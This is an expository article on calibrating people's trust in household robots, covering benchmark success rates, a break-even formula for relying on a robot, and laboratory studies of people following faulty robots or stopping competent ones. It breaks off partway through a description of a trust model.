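# Calibrating people's trust in household robots

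## What calibrated trust in a home robot is and how it is measured

Calibrated trust in a robot is trust that matches the robot's actual ability at each task, so that people rely on it when they should and not otherwise. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where people have followed failing machines and rejected working ones. Companies are now building robots to tidy and fold laundry in private homes, where the person in charge is usually an untrained owner.

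Suppose a two-armed robot clears the table after dinner. It has dropped a full saucepan twice this week, but when it reaches for the saucepan again, its owner keeps reading in the next room. This is overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its ability on the task warrants. Later the robot reaches for a wine glass. It has handled wine glasses without trouble for months, but the owner runs in and takes the glass away. This is undertrust, which means relying on a robot less than its ability warrants. Undertrust is easy to miss because nothing breaks, but it leaves the owner doing work the robot could do.

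### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the field starts from a definition in Lee and See's 2004 paper. *Trust in automation* defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine, or another person, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does, such as letting the robot act, following its advice or leaving it unwatched. Trust and reliance often don't match. An owner may trust the robot with the laundry but still fold it by hand because explaining the job takes longer than doing it. Someone holding a baby may let the robot carry on without trusting it, because she can't easily step in.

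In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker review work suggesting that people hand a job to automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise do the job themselves. A later study with a higher level of automation did not find this pattern.

A robot's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on for a given task in a given setting. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, stress that trustworthiness depends on context and must hold for bystanders as well as direct users. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, point out that feelings, character and the situation all affect a person's trust, so neither trust nor trustworthiness can be inferred from the other.

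Some sociologists object to using the word "trust" for robots. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) sets out their argument that trust between people creates obligations on both sides and can be betrayed, whereas a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them. On this view, researchers who study "trust in robots" are really studying reliance. The distinction matters little for deciding when to leave a robot alone with a wine glass. It matters more for the company behind the robot, which can break a promise about who looks at the camera images, for example. Wacquez and colleagues note that research on social robots barely covers trust in institutions.

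Two older terms describe these errors as behaviour. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. They blamed much disuse on false alarms, which teach people to ignore a system that is sometimes right. In Lee and See's account, overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse, though not inevitably. For example, someone who overtrusts a robot but never switches it on does not misuse it.

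### How a robot foundation model turns a request into movement

A robot vacuum cleaner does one job, but many newer household robots run on a robot foundation model, a large model trained on many tasks that turns instructions and camera images into robot actions. To build one, also called a vision-language-action model, engineers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the method to the model RT-2, which wrote robot actions as if they were text.

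*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recent system from the company Physical Intelligence carries out a request such as cleaning the kitchen. One part of the system turns the request into the next small job, such as opening the fridge door. A second part, an image generator, uses the current camera view to produce a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. It makes a new picture whenever the small job changes or four seconds have passed. The main model, which has about 5 billion parameters, takes in the request, the small job, the picture, up to four camera views and the positions of the robot's joints. It then computes a run of 50 movement commands, about one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before the model computes a new run from fresh images, so the robot adjusts its movements two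 or three times a second.

The engineers add labels for top quality and no mistakes to each request, and these steer the movements towards the better examples in the training data. But neither the labels nor those commands give the owner an estimate of how likely the fridge door is to open. Whether a robot can produce such an estimate, and how accurate it would be, is a separate question.

The model's ability depends heavily on the recordings it was trained on, which the owner cannot see. Ai and colleagues explain that if robots in the recordings always did the same thing in a certain scene, the model will often repeat it whatever the instruction. In their own recordings, rubbish goes into a bin and dishes into a tub. When they tested the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much better than its predecessors.

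Small physical changes can matter as much. Kadam and Parsa review tests built on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on the standard version, but in 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. The newer π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks. In a separate set of tests, changing the camera viewpoint or the arm's starting position cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

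Even in undisturbed conditions, a model can do one chore reliably and fail at another most of the time. *SLA* (2026) tested one model on 24 tasks in simulated kitchens, with 150 trials of each. The model closed a drawer in 97.3% of trials but moved items from cabinet to counter in only 21.3%. It turned off the tap in 94.0% of trials and the stove in 22.7%. Those two tasks seem nearly the same to a person, so someone who had watched the robot turn off the tap would probably trust it to turn off the stove.

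Task length explains part of the unevenness. If a job has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time. Results for another model in *ZimaBlue* (2026), tested in simulated kitchens with 50 trials per task, partly fit this pattern. It succeeded in 96% of trials at closing a fridge, 54% at loading a dishwasher and 6% at packing identical lunches. But it also scrubbed a cutting board in 90% of trials and turned off a stove, a single short action, in only 46%. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found a similar spread on a low-cost arm, where success across all the models ranged from 70% to 95% at transferring a pen and from 0% to 10% at sorting by colour. Those numbers are rough, with 20 attempts per task, but the gap between the two tasks is too large to be noise.

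Results from real homes are scarcer. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports figures that the company Figure published in September 2026 for its Helix 2.5 model. Its humanoid robots finished 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, on chores such as folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted only if the robot completed the whole task. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour finished 9%. This is fast progress, but the 56% is an average across chores, so an owner can't use it to judge how reliably the robot folds towels.

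Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and capability, and resolution as how finely a person's trust separates high ability from low. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole machine, and temporal specificity when it changes as the robot's ability changes. The *SLA* model shows why calibration alone isn't enough. Its success rates on the drawer and the stove average 60%, so an owner who expects 60% on both jobs is right on average but off by 37 points on each.

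### What sets homes apart

The accidents that started this research happened to professionals. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Lewis and colleagues mention many reports in which pilots attributed their failure to monitor systems such as the autopilot to excessive trust in them. All these people had training and procedures and still trusted automation too much or too little, so a family with a new robot has little reason to expect to do better.

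Nobody in the family has taken a course on the robot. Children and visitors also use it, and visitors don't know what the family has learned about the saucepans. Lee and See observe that reputation and gossip shape trust between people before they have any direct contact. Similarly, people's first opinion of the robot may come from an advertisement or a neighbour's story.

A robot that someone watched in the morning may perform differently when she leaves it alone that evening, because one person has moved the mugs to another shelf, another has switched a setting in the app, or a child has knocked the camera. The LIBERO results give some idea of how far performance can fall. Updates also change the robot. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 did, so an opinion formed on the older versions would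 now be too pessimistic. However, a better average does not guarantee that every task has improved.

A factory can assign someone to decide when a robot may run unattended, but in a home that decision falls to whoever is nearest. Parasuraman and Riley called a version of this problem "automation abuse", meaning the automation of functions without due regard for the consequences for the people involved. People are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. With a household robot, that is mostly watching it, and the owner may not know what to watch for.

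### Four outcomes, and what an average hides

Each time a robot starts a task, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the person relies on the robot and whether it would succeed.

| | The robot would succeed | The robot would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The person relies on it** | The job gets done and the person saves the effort | The pan lands on the floor (overtrust, if the odds were poor) |
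| **The person does not rely on it** | The person does work the robot could have done (undertrust, if the odds were good) | The person prevents a failure |

Overtrust and undertrust are judged against the robot's ability on a task, so a single result can't show whether a decision to rely on the robot was an error. That takes many attempts or a known success rate. For example, a robot that handles glasses correctly 99 times in 100 will eventually break one, but an owner who was reading instead of watching it at that moment made no mistake.

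A further difficulty with the bottom row is that once the owner has moved the glass out of the robot's path, nobody finds out what the robot would have done. In a laboratory, the experimenter often knows, having programmed the robot to succeed or fail. Records from real homes will tend to show overtrust more clearly than undertrust, because people can see when the robot breaks a glass but not when they moved one needlessly.

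*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a state with neither misuse nor disuse, which means the two error cells in the table stay empty. An average trust score does not measure either kind of error. Suppose a robot takes on ten jobs and would succeed at seven. One owner stops it on exactly the three jobs it would have failed, and so makes no errors. Another stops it on three jobs it would have done well and lets all three failures happen, making six errors. Both owners have let the robot act seven times in ten, and both may give the same trust rating on a questionnaire.

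A rise in average trust is just as hard to interpret. If a friendlier voice makes people trust a robot more on every task, they will stop taking both wine glasses and saucepans away from it. In Kalluri's (2026) *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust score, 73.2, and the lowest task success, 33.4%. The scenario with the lowest trust, 38.2, had the highest productivity. The simulation shows that a team can have a high trust score while failing two times in three, but not how often this happens, because no people took part and the simulated teams followed rules that Kalluri wrote.

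### Questionnaires, behaviour and predictions

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure an attitude. Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, wrote a well-known set of questions about trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used four of them while people cleared a table with a robot. The questions ask how far a person can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. People answer each on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the answers. Chen and colleagues asked again after every object to track changes in trust. None of the questions mentions a particular object, though, and Chen and colleagues concede that a single number for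 the whole robot may be too crude.

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which has separate items for a robot's capability and its moral character, such as whether it is sincere. Muir's questions combine the two. The distinction is useful in a home because a family may be confident that the robot can fold towels but much less confident about a camera in the bedroom, and a single score would hide that difference.

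The quality of trust questionnaires varies a good deal. Lewis and colleagues complain that many researchers write their own short questionnaires for each study and do little of the checking that psychologists apply to measures of trust between people. They name three scales for trust in automation that were developed systematically. Some critics dismiss the whole notion of trust in automation as an unfalsifiable "folk model". That seems too harsh if trust scores predict what people do, but researchers have to test the prediction each time. Lewis and colleagues cite work in which a robot's errors lowered people's ratings of its reliability but did not affect whether they followed its advice.

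Behaviour is therefore the second kind of evidence. Compliance is the share of the robot's instructions or advice that people follow, and it suits robots that give directions. Intervention rate is the share of the robot's attempts that people stop or take over, and it suits robots that act. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend using it alongside questionnaires to test whether people can anticipate a robot's movements. Both measures have the great advantage of recording actions that have consequences. But people may comply out of politeness or intervene because they are in a hurry. And as the two owners above show, neither rate measures calibration until somebody sorts the occasions by whether the robot was right.

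A third approach is to ask the person before each attempt how likely the robot is to succeed, then compare the predictions with the results. One common score, borrowed from weather forecasting, squares the gap between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An owner who says 90% scores 0.01 if the robot succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, and a lower average over many attempts is better. Of all these measures, predictions come closest to calibration as Lee and See define it, because forecasts and success rates are on the same scale, whereas a trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any success rate. The drawback is that people may not act on what they predict. Someone may know that the robot fails with saucepans one time in four and still leave it unsupervised with one.

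### The break-even success rate

Whether one failure in four is acceptable depends on what success and failure are worth. Let *G* be the gain when the robot succeeds and *L* the loss when it fails, both measured against doing the task oneself. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, letting it act is worth on average

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Doing the task oneself is worth zero, since that is the baseline. Letting the robot act is therefore the better choice when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranging gives the break-even success rate:

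*p\** = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Above *p\** the person does better to rely on the robot, and below it they do better to step in.

Chen and colleagues used payoffs that fit the formula directly, because participants neither gained nor lost points by intervening. Participants gained 3 points if the robot cleared a wine glass and lost 9 if it broke the glass. For a can of fish, the gain was 2 points and the loss was 4, because the contents would spill. For a sealed water bottle, the gain was 1 point and there was no loss if the robot dropped it, because the person could pick it up.

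| Object | Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Break-even rate *p\** | Average result if the robot succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 3 | 9 | 9/12 = 75% | −0.6 |
| Fish can | 2 | 4 | 4/6 = 67% | +0.2 |
| Sealed bottle | 1 | 0 | 0/1 = 0% | +0.7 |

The break-even rate depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the owner has arthritis, and lifting the glass herself is as bad for her as losing 3 points. Compared with that, a robot success is worth 6 points and a breakage loses only 6, so the break-even rate for the glass falls from 75% to 50%. If instead there is a toddler on the kitchen floor, and the danger of broken glass triples the original loss to 27 points, the rate rises to 90%. The rate changes even though the robot is the same, so two people in one household can both be right when one lets it carry the glasses and the other refuses.

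By the same formula, the success rate a robot needs rises quickly with the seriousness of a failure. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, as it might be for a stove left on in an empty house, the robot has to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure to be reasonably sure of that. The published trials of household tasks run to 20, 50 or 150 attempts, which is enough to justify relying on a robot for drawers and towels but far too few for the stove, even if every attempt had succeeded.

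In the model that Chen and colleagues fitted to their data, the chance that a person leaves the robot alone rises smoothly with the expected payoff and passes 50% at the break-even point, *p\**. Somebody who believes the robot has a 90% chance of handling the wine glass successfully would still stop it about one time in seven. An occasional intervention is therefore weak evidence that a person has misjudged the robot, and researchers need a pattern over many attempts. The formula also leaves out a third option, letting the robot start while standing close enough to catch the glass. That reduces the loss but takes up the time the robot was supposed to save.

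The last column of the table assumes a robot that succeeds 70% of the time with every object. Its owner should let it handle the bottles and, by a small margin, the fish can, but should carry the wine glass herself. If an update raises the robot's success rate to 80%, letting it carry the glass has an average value of +0.6, so she should leave that to the robot too.

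## Laboratory experiments in which people follow faulty robots

An owner can use a break-even rate only if a robot's failures change what she does next. In several laboratory experiments, people noticed a robot's mistakes and then did what it asked anyway. Researchers usually call this overtrust, but the name fits some results better than others because the experimenters did not always establish what the right decision would have been.

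### A staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known of these experiments, and Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and nobody had told the volunteers to expect an emergency. The robot led 13 people straight to the room, but with another 13 it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When people opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up, pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with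 exit signs.

All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. The researchers had expected those 13 to go their own way. But 13 is a small sample. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, everyone in a group of 13 would follow it about one time in 18. The result rules out a large effect of the earlier mistake but not a modest one.

The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. Wagner's slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* list three conditions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot (five people) and incorrect guidance (six people), which leaves five for the broken robot. Some volunteers saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

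R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. The first 26 all followed, so of the 16 people in the extra conditions, 11 followed, two waited and three left. Most of the people the robot sent towards the dark room did not take the safe way out. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) later reported in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 27 of 29 people followed or stood by the robot after seeing it fail, one more than the 2016 totals imply. Wagner (2021) separately warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people may delay leaving a burning building because they expect a robot to come for them, a risk illustrated by the two who waited.

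It was reasonable for the first 26 people to head for the back of the building, because the robot pointed them to a real exit and smoke filled the hallway they had arrived by. The evidence of overtrust comes mainly from the six people in the dark-room condition, where following the robot could only waste time or trap them. That is very little evidence for a finding that other researchers now treat as established. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, cites the danger of people following a malfunctioning robot as one reason to design robots that keep out of evacuees' way instead of guiding them.

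### Why the same mistake mattered on a screen

In similar experiments that the same team had run on a computer, mistakes did reduce people's trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online workers to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. One kind of bad robot took 90 seconds, and another stopped in a corner with no exit. After poor guidance in the first maze, the share of people who reported trusting the robot fell by 53%. Their reports matched their choices closely, with a correlation of 0.745, where 1 is a perfect match.

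What people stood to lose affected whether they kept following a robot after it failed. Wagner and colleagues compare a version in which participants had to escape within 30 seconds to "survive" with one in which a slow exit cost them part of a $1 bonus. After one failure, decisions to follow the robot fell by 50% in the survival version but by only 30% in the bonus version, although people in the bonus version also reported losing trust. Their comments explain the gap. Those who distrusted the robot kept using it because they thought a poor guide was better than none. They may well have been right, since the alternative was to wander a maze alone, and it would be a mistake to count their continued reliance as overtrust.

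A later simulation closely resembled the staged fire. A robot met people at the entrance of a virtual office, took a needlessly long route to a meeting room, and reappeared when an emergency began. Far fewer people followed it than followed a robot that had taken the direct route. In the staged fire, which took place in a real corridor, a detour had not reduced the number of people who followed the robot.

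Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that a feeling of real danger may raise people's trust in a robot, partly because it lets them shift responsibility onto the machine. That is possible, but in the maze experiments the survival story made people more sensitive to the robot's failure, so real danger would have to have the opposite effect from imagined danger. The robot's physical presence may also raise trust. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link.

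A simpler explanation, which seems more convincing, is that the people in the smoke did not realise they had a choice. Online participants had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, but nobody asked the people in the smoke, and many of them never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede this possibility, and that the behaviour may then not have involved trust at all. They also point to earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions. If this explanation is right, the staged fire is better evidence about attention than about misplaced confidence.

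It also matters that the robot was the only guide in the corridor. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which people could follow either a robot or groups of people running towards a different exit, and most followed the groups.

In pilot runs for the maze studies, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tried a robot that searched the whole maze except for the place where the exit was. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising that it had failed. Others watched a robot drive repeatedly into a wall and did not understand that it was stuck. The researchers dropped these behaviours and kept failures that people could recognise, so the published experiments show how people respond to obvious failures. Many failures in a home will be harder to spot, such as a robot putting away a pan that is still greasy.

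### Odd requests in a friend's house

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in the Robot House, a realistic home that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and the friend's robot received them. In its correct mode, the robot did what the guest selected and moved smoothly. In its faulty mode, it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

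The robot then made four strange requests. It asked the guest to throw away a pile of unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. It then asked the guest to pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and gave the guest the password to the friend's account.

Guests who met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as guests who met the robot that worked correctly. Most people in both groups went along with the requests. The request mattered more than the robot's record, and in particular whether the guest could undo the result. For example, guests could take letters back out of a bin but couldn't recover juice poured into soil.

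The finding that faults hardly changed compliance is weaker than it sounds, because an experiment with 40 people split between two groups would usually miss even a 20-point difference. It is still striking that the faults were obvious enough to lower the ratings but had no detectable effect on what people did. A company that tested its robot only with questionnaires would conclude that customers had learned to be careful, when they might be following the robot's requests as readily as before.

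The effect of reversibility is more encouraging. A guest who can retrieve the letters loses little by complying, so the break-even formula justifies doing so on weaker evidence than the plant would require. People seem to have considered the consequences of an error, even though they gave little weight to its likelihood. However, reversibility is a poor guide to harm, because a guest who closes the friend's laptop will still remember what was on the screen.

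### A robot that contradicts someone's memory

The requests in the Hertfordshire experiment were plainly odd, but a more realistic problem arises when a robot says something plausible that the person remembers differently. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online a first-person video of a conversation with a Furhat, a talking robot head. The robot, which looks after a family's health records, tells the user that it is 4 p.m. and time to take a medicine, but the user remembers the time as 5 p.m.

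The researchers made four versions of the video. In the high-transparency versions, the robot answered the user's doubts with details from its records, including a schedule change someone had made from an iPad through the family's shared account. In the low-transparency versions, it just repeated the time. In half of the videos, the robot was also sociable, greeting the user, recalling earlier conversations, showing empathy and gesturing.

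When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 people chose the robot's time, 53 chose the time the user remembered, and ten gave other answers. Among people who picked one of the two times, 61 of 83 chose the robot's time when the robot was less transparent, compared with 52 of 83 when it was more transparent. With the less sociable robot, 51 of 82 chose its time, compared with 62 of 84 with the more sociable one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

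Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust here, but the scenario never establishes which source was right. If taking the medicine an hour early is as bad as taking it an hour late, the break-even point is 50%, and the user should follow whichever source is more likely to be correct. An electronic schedule is often more reliable than memory, so the majority may have judged well. Participants were also judging a stranger's memory, described in a video, rather than their own, and the listed answers omitted the obvious precaution of checking the packet. The break-even point would be different for other errors. Salem and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, imagine a malfunctioning robot that reminds a person with dementia about the same dose several times. Following those reminders could cause an overdose, so a robot would need to be right nearly always to deserve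 unquestioning obedience.

Participants' explanations for the disagreement are also evidence against the label. The researchers asked participants what had most likely caused the disagreement, and their answers were closely related to their choices.

| Most likely cause, in the participant's view | People | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |
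| The robot had malfunctioned or had wrong information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else had changed the schedule | 35 | 12 (34%) |

Most people who blamed the user followed the robot, and most who blamed the robot or another person did not. People with calibrated trust would behave this way if their explanations were correct. The doubtful cases are the 28 people in the last two rows who suspected the robot's information but still chose its time. Even some of them may have had a reason, since a partner who changes a schedule might be correcting it.

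All the results in the table call for caution because participants chose a time before explaining the disagreement, so some may have picked an explanation to suit their choice. Similarly, after the staged fire, 81% of people said that following the robot meant they had trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred their trust from what they had just done.

Transparency did change people's explanations. With the less transparent robot, 50% of people blamed the user and 5% thought someone else had altered the schedule. With the more transparent one, those shares were 22% and 35%. If explanations affected choices as strongly as the table suggests, this shift should have reduced the share of people who followed the robot by about 16 percentage points. That share fell by 11 points, and an experiment of this size would often fail to detect a fall of either size. The results therefore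 don't establish that showing people a robot's records has no effect on what they do.

Wang and colleagues also measured trust with a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, but it was less informative. People who sided with the robot rated its performance at 4.68 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 for those who sided with their own memory, and the difference was not significant.

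### Attentiveness and fluent speech

A robot can also earn trust through qualities unrelated to the task. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested this with 80 students and a robotic dog that a hidden researcher controlled. In the first part, the student and the dog took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes that carried the key to a code. The dog was either good or bad at searching and, independently, either attentive or inattentive. An attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube and hung its head when the student didn't. An inattentive dog kept its distance and ignored the results.

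In the second part, each student solved nine puzzles from a standard reasoning test by choosing one of four shapes to complete a pattern. Before each choice, the robot dog walked to the answer it recommended. It was right on the three easiest puzzles and wrong on five of the other six. The researchers measured reliance by counting how often students copied the wrong answers.

Students who had worked with a bad but attentive robot dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a good one. Only the dog that had been both bad and inattentive had less influence. Several students treated attentiveness as a sign of ability. "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is", said one, who concluded that you could rely on it.

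The evidence on behaviour is not strong. The key comparison, between the attentive and inattentive versions of the bad dog, had a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Students had nothing at stake in the puzzles and got no feedback on them, and the researchers had warned them that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes. Attentiveness had a much clearer effect on the trust questionnaire (p < 0.001). So it very probably raised students' trust, and it may have made them more willing to copy wrong answers.

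Manor and colleagues regard this as useful and suggest that a warehouse robot arm could use cheerful gestures to keep a worker's trust even if it makes occasional errors. For calibrating trust, this is close to the opposite of what a robot should do. Dropping its head in sympathy does not make a robot dog better at puzzles, and a worker who trusts the arm because it is cheerful benefits less from having seen it fail.

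Fluent speech could mislead people in the same way. A household robot that uses a language model may discuss a recipe perfectly and still be unable to lift the pan. Speaking well and handling objects well are separate abilities, but an owner may see them as signs of one general intelligence. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda, argues that people give human-like robots a different kind of trust than they give a factory arm. If so, they may also give some of that trust to a robot that talks like a person, whatever its body looks like.

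There is little direct evidence on whether people would rely on a chatty robot when it is wrong. Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, had 58 people assemble a structure from plastic pipes while a robot arm fetched parts. The arm spoke only about the pipes to half of them, and also made small talk, written by the language model GPT-4o, with the other half. People who got the small talk reported significantly more rapport with the arm, although it had no face, and took longer to finish. But the main measures were rapport, boredom, time taken and willingness to work with the robot again, none of which shows whether people would have relied on the arm if it had been wrong.

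*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use language models. It finds that the work is largely exploratory and uses widely differing methods, and it lists keeping users' trust at an appropriate level among the open challenges. Fluent speech is a plausible cause of overtrust, but this has not been established. Establishing it would take a clear result from a test that gives people the same robot with the same successes and failures, varies only how well it talks, and counts how often they rely on it when it is right and when it is wrong.

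### How much of this is an artefact of the laboratory?

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that people behaved as they did because they were in an experiment. Ethics committees do not let researchers put volunteers in real danger, and volunteers know it. After the staged fire, several people dismissed the risk as part of the study, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke without feeling in immediate danger. Wagner's slides show low scores for realism. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' own doubts, including that people may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

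The Hertfordshire team asked guests to explain their decisions in writing. Eight of the 40 mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally act this way. Since the question did not ask about the experiment, Salem and colleagues suspect the true number was higher. Twenty-six wrote that they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers called "autopilot mode", and six expressed regret. Some guests saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, so when it asked them to water a plant with orange juice, they may have felt that the university was asking.

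This objection explains much of the behavior, but probably not all of it. People followed the robot's directions whether or not they found the emergency realistic. Online workers also know they are in a study, yet a single failure halved the number who followed the robot in the survival maze. A guest who obeys only to please a researcher has little reason to treat letters differently from a plant, so the reversibility result suggests that at least some guests were thinking about consequences. It is reasonable to expect the same tendencies outside the laboratory, but not the same percentages, and certainly not 100%.

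How much these tendencies carry over to the home depends on their cause. Georgia Tech's researchers suspect that their robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. Some of the Hertfordshire guests mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers obeyed a scientist's orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. If authority is the cause, an owner who gives the robot orders all day should be fairly unlikely to follow its faulty instructions. A patient whose doctor has prescribed a health robot would be more likely to follow them, as would a child whose parents have said to obey the robot.

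Politeness would affect a different group. The people in the Robot House were guests, and guests tend to go along with a household's customs, even odd ones. If politeness explains why they obeyed, the people most likely to obey a faulty household robot are those who have just met it, such as a babysitter or a new carer. The owner would stop obeying it within a week or so.

Apparent legitimacy is harder to dispel with experience. The staged-fire researchers noted that people still believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail at a related job. A sign that reads "Emergency Guide Robot" implies that somebody has checked the machine. Similarly, a food-delivery disguise helped another robot get students to let it into a locked dormitory. The Hertfordshire robot had the friend's password, which a guest could reasonably take as proof that the friend had authorised it. Household robots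 will have many such credentials, including a well-known brand and access to the family calendar. An inexpensive experiment could test whether legitimacy is the main cause. If it is, owners should obey a robot sold as a medication assistant more than the same machine sold as a general helper, even if they have watched both make the same mistakes.

The belief that the experimenter keeps everyone safe ought to disappear at home, where there is no experimenter, but trust in the robot's makers may replace it. One Hertfordshire guest expressed this kind of trust when explaining that "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately". An owner who assumes that no company would sell a robot that could start a fire has much the same reason to relax as a volunteer in a university experiment, but she has less protection if she is wrong.

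Following a robot also differs from leaving it alone. In these experiments the robot pointed or made a request, and the person then had to walk to an exit, pour the juice or choose an answer, which gave them a moment to refuse. A robot that reaches for a saucepan doesn't ask for anything, so its owner has to notice the danger and interrupt. Authority and politeness should matter less in that situation, and inattention should matter much more. We therefore can't use compliance rates from the laboratory to estimate how often an owner will fail to stop a robot that is about to drop something.

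An hour-long experiment also can't show how people judge a robot they have lived with for years. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one mistake with severe consequences. The volunteers in these experiments had known their robots for only a few minutes, so they had little to judge them by except a label and one or two errors. An owner reassured by two years of correct work might have stopped watching the robot long before it made the mistake.

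## Laboratory experiments in which people stop or ignore competent robots

People also interrupt robots that would have done the job. Chen and colleagues had a robot arm clear a table holding three bottles of water, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm never dropped anything. Each time it started moving towards an object, the person working with it could let it continue or pick up the object first, and many people picked up the wine glass themselves.

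The researchers ran this experiment online, where 201 people watched videos of the arm and chose when to step in, and then in a laboratory, where 20 people worked with a real arm. They varied the order in which the arm took the objects. With about half of the participants, it reached for the most valuable objects first, beginning with the glass, then the can and then the bottles. With the others, it followed an order that the researchers had derived from a mathematical model of trust.

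### Trust as a hidden number

In the model, a person's trust is a number from 1 to 7 that the robot cannot see. After every object, the number changes according to what happened. If trust was *T* before, its expected value afterwards is

*aT* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the outcome. A success with a bottle has one pair of values, for example, and a failure with the can has another. Chen and colleagues estimated the values from the trust ratings of 222 people in an earlier online round. Some of them worked with a robot that never failed and others with one that often did. Successes raised trust. Failures lowered it, most steeply among people who had trusted the robot most. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly, so undertrust tends not to correct itself. Someone who always takes the glass never sees the robot carry one.

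The model then converts trust into the person's belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object, and combines this belief with the payoffs to calculate how likely they are to leave the robot alone. Someone who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the wine glass would leave the robot alone about 14% of the time.

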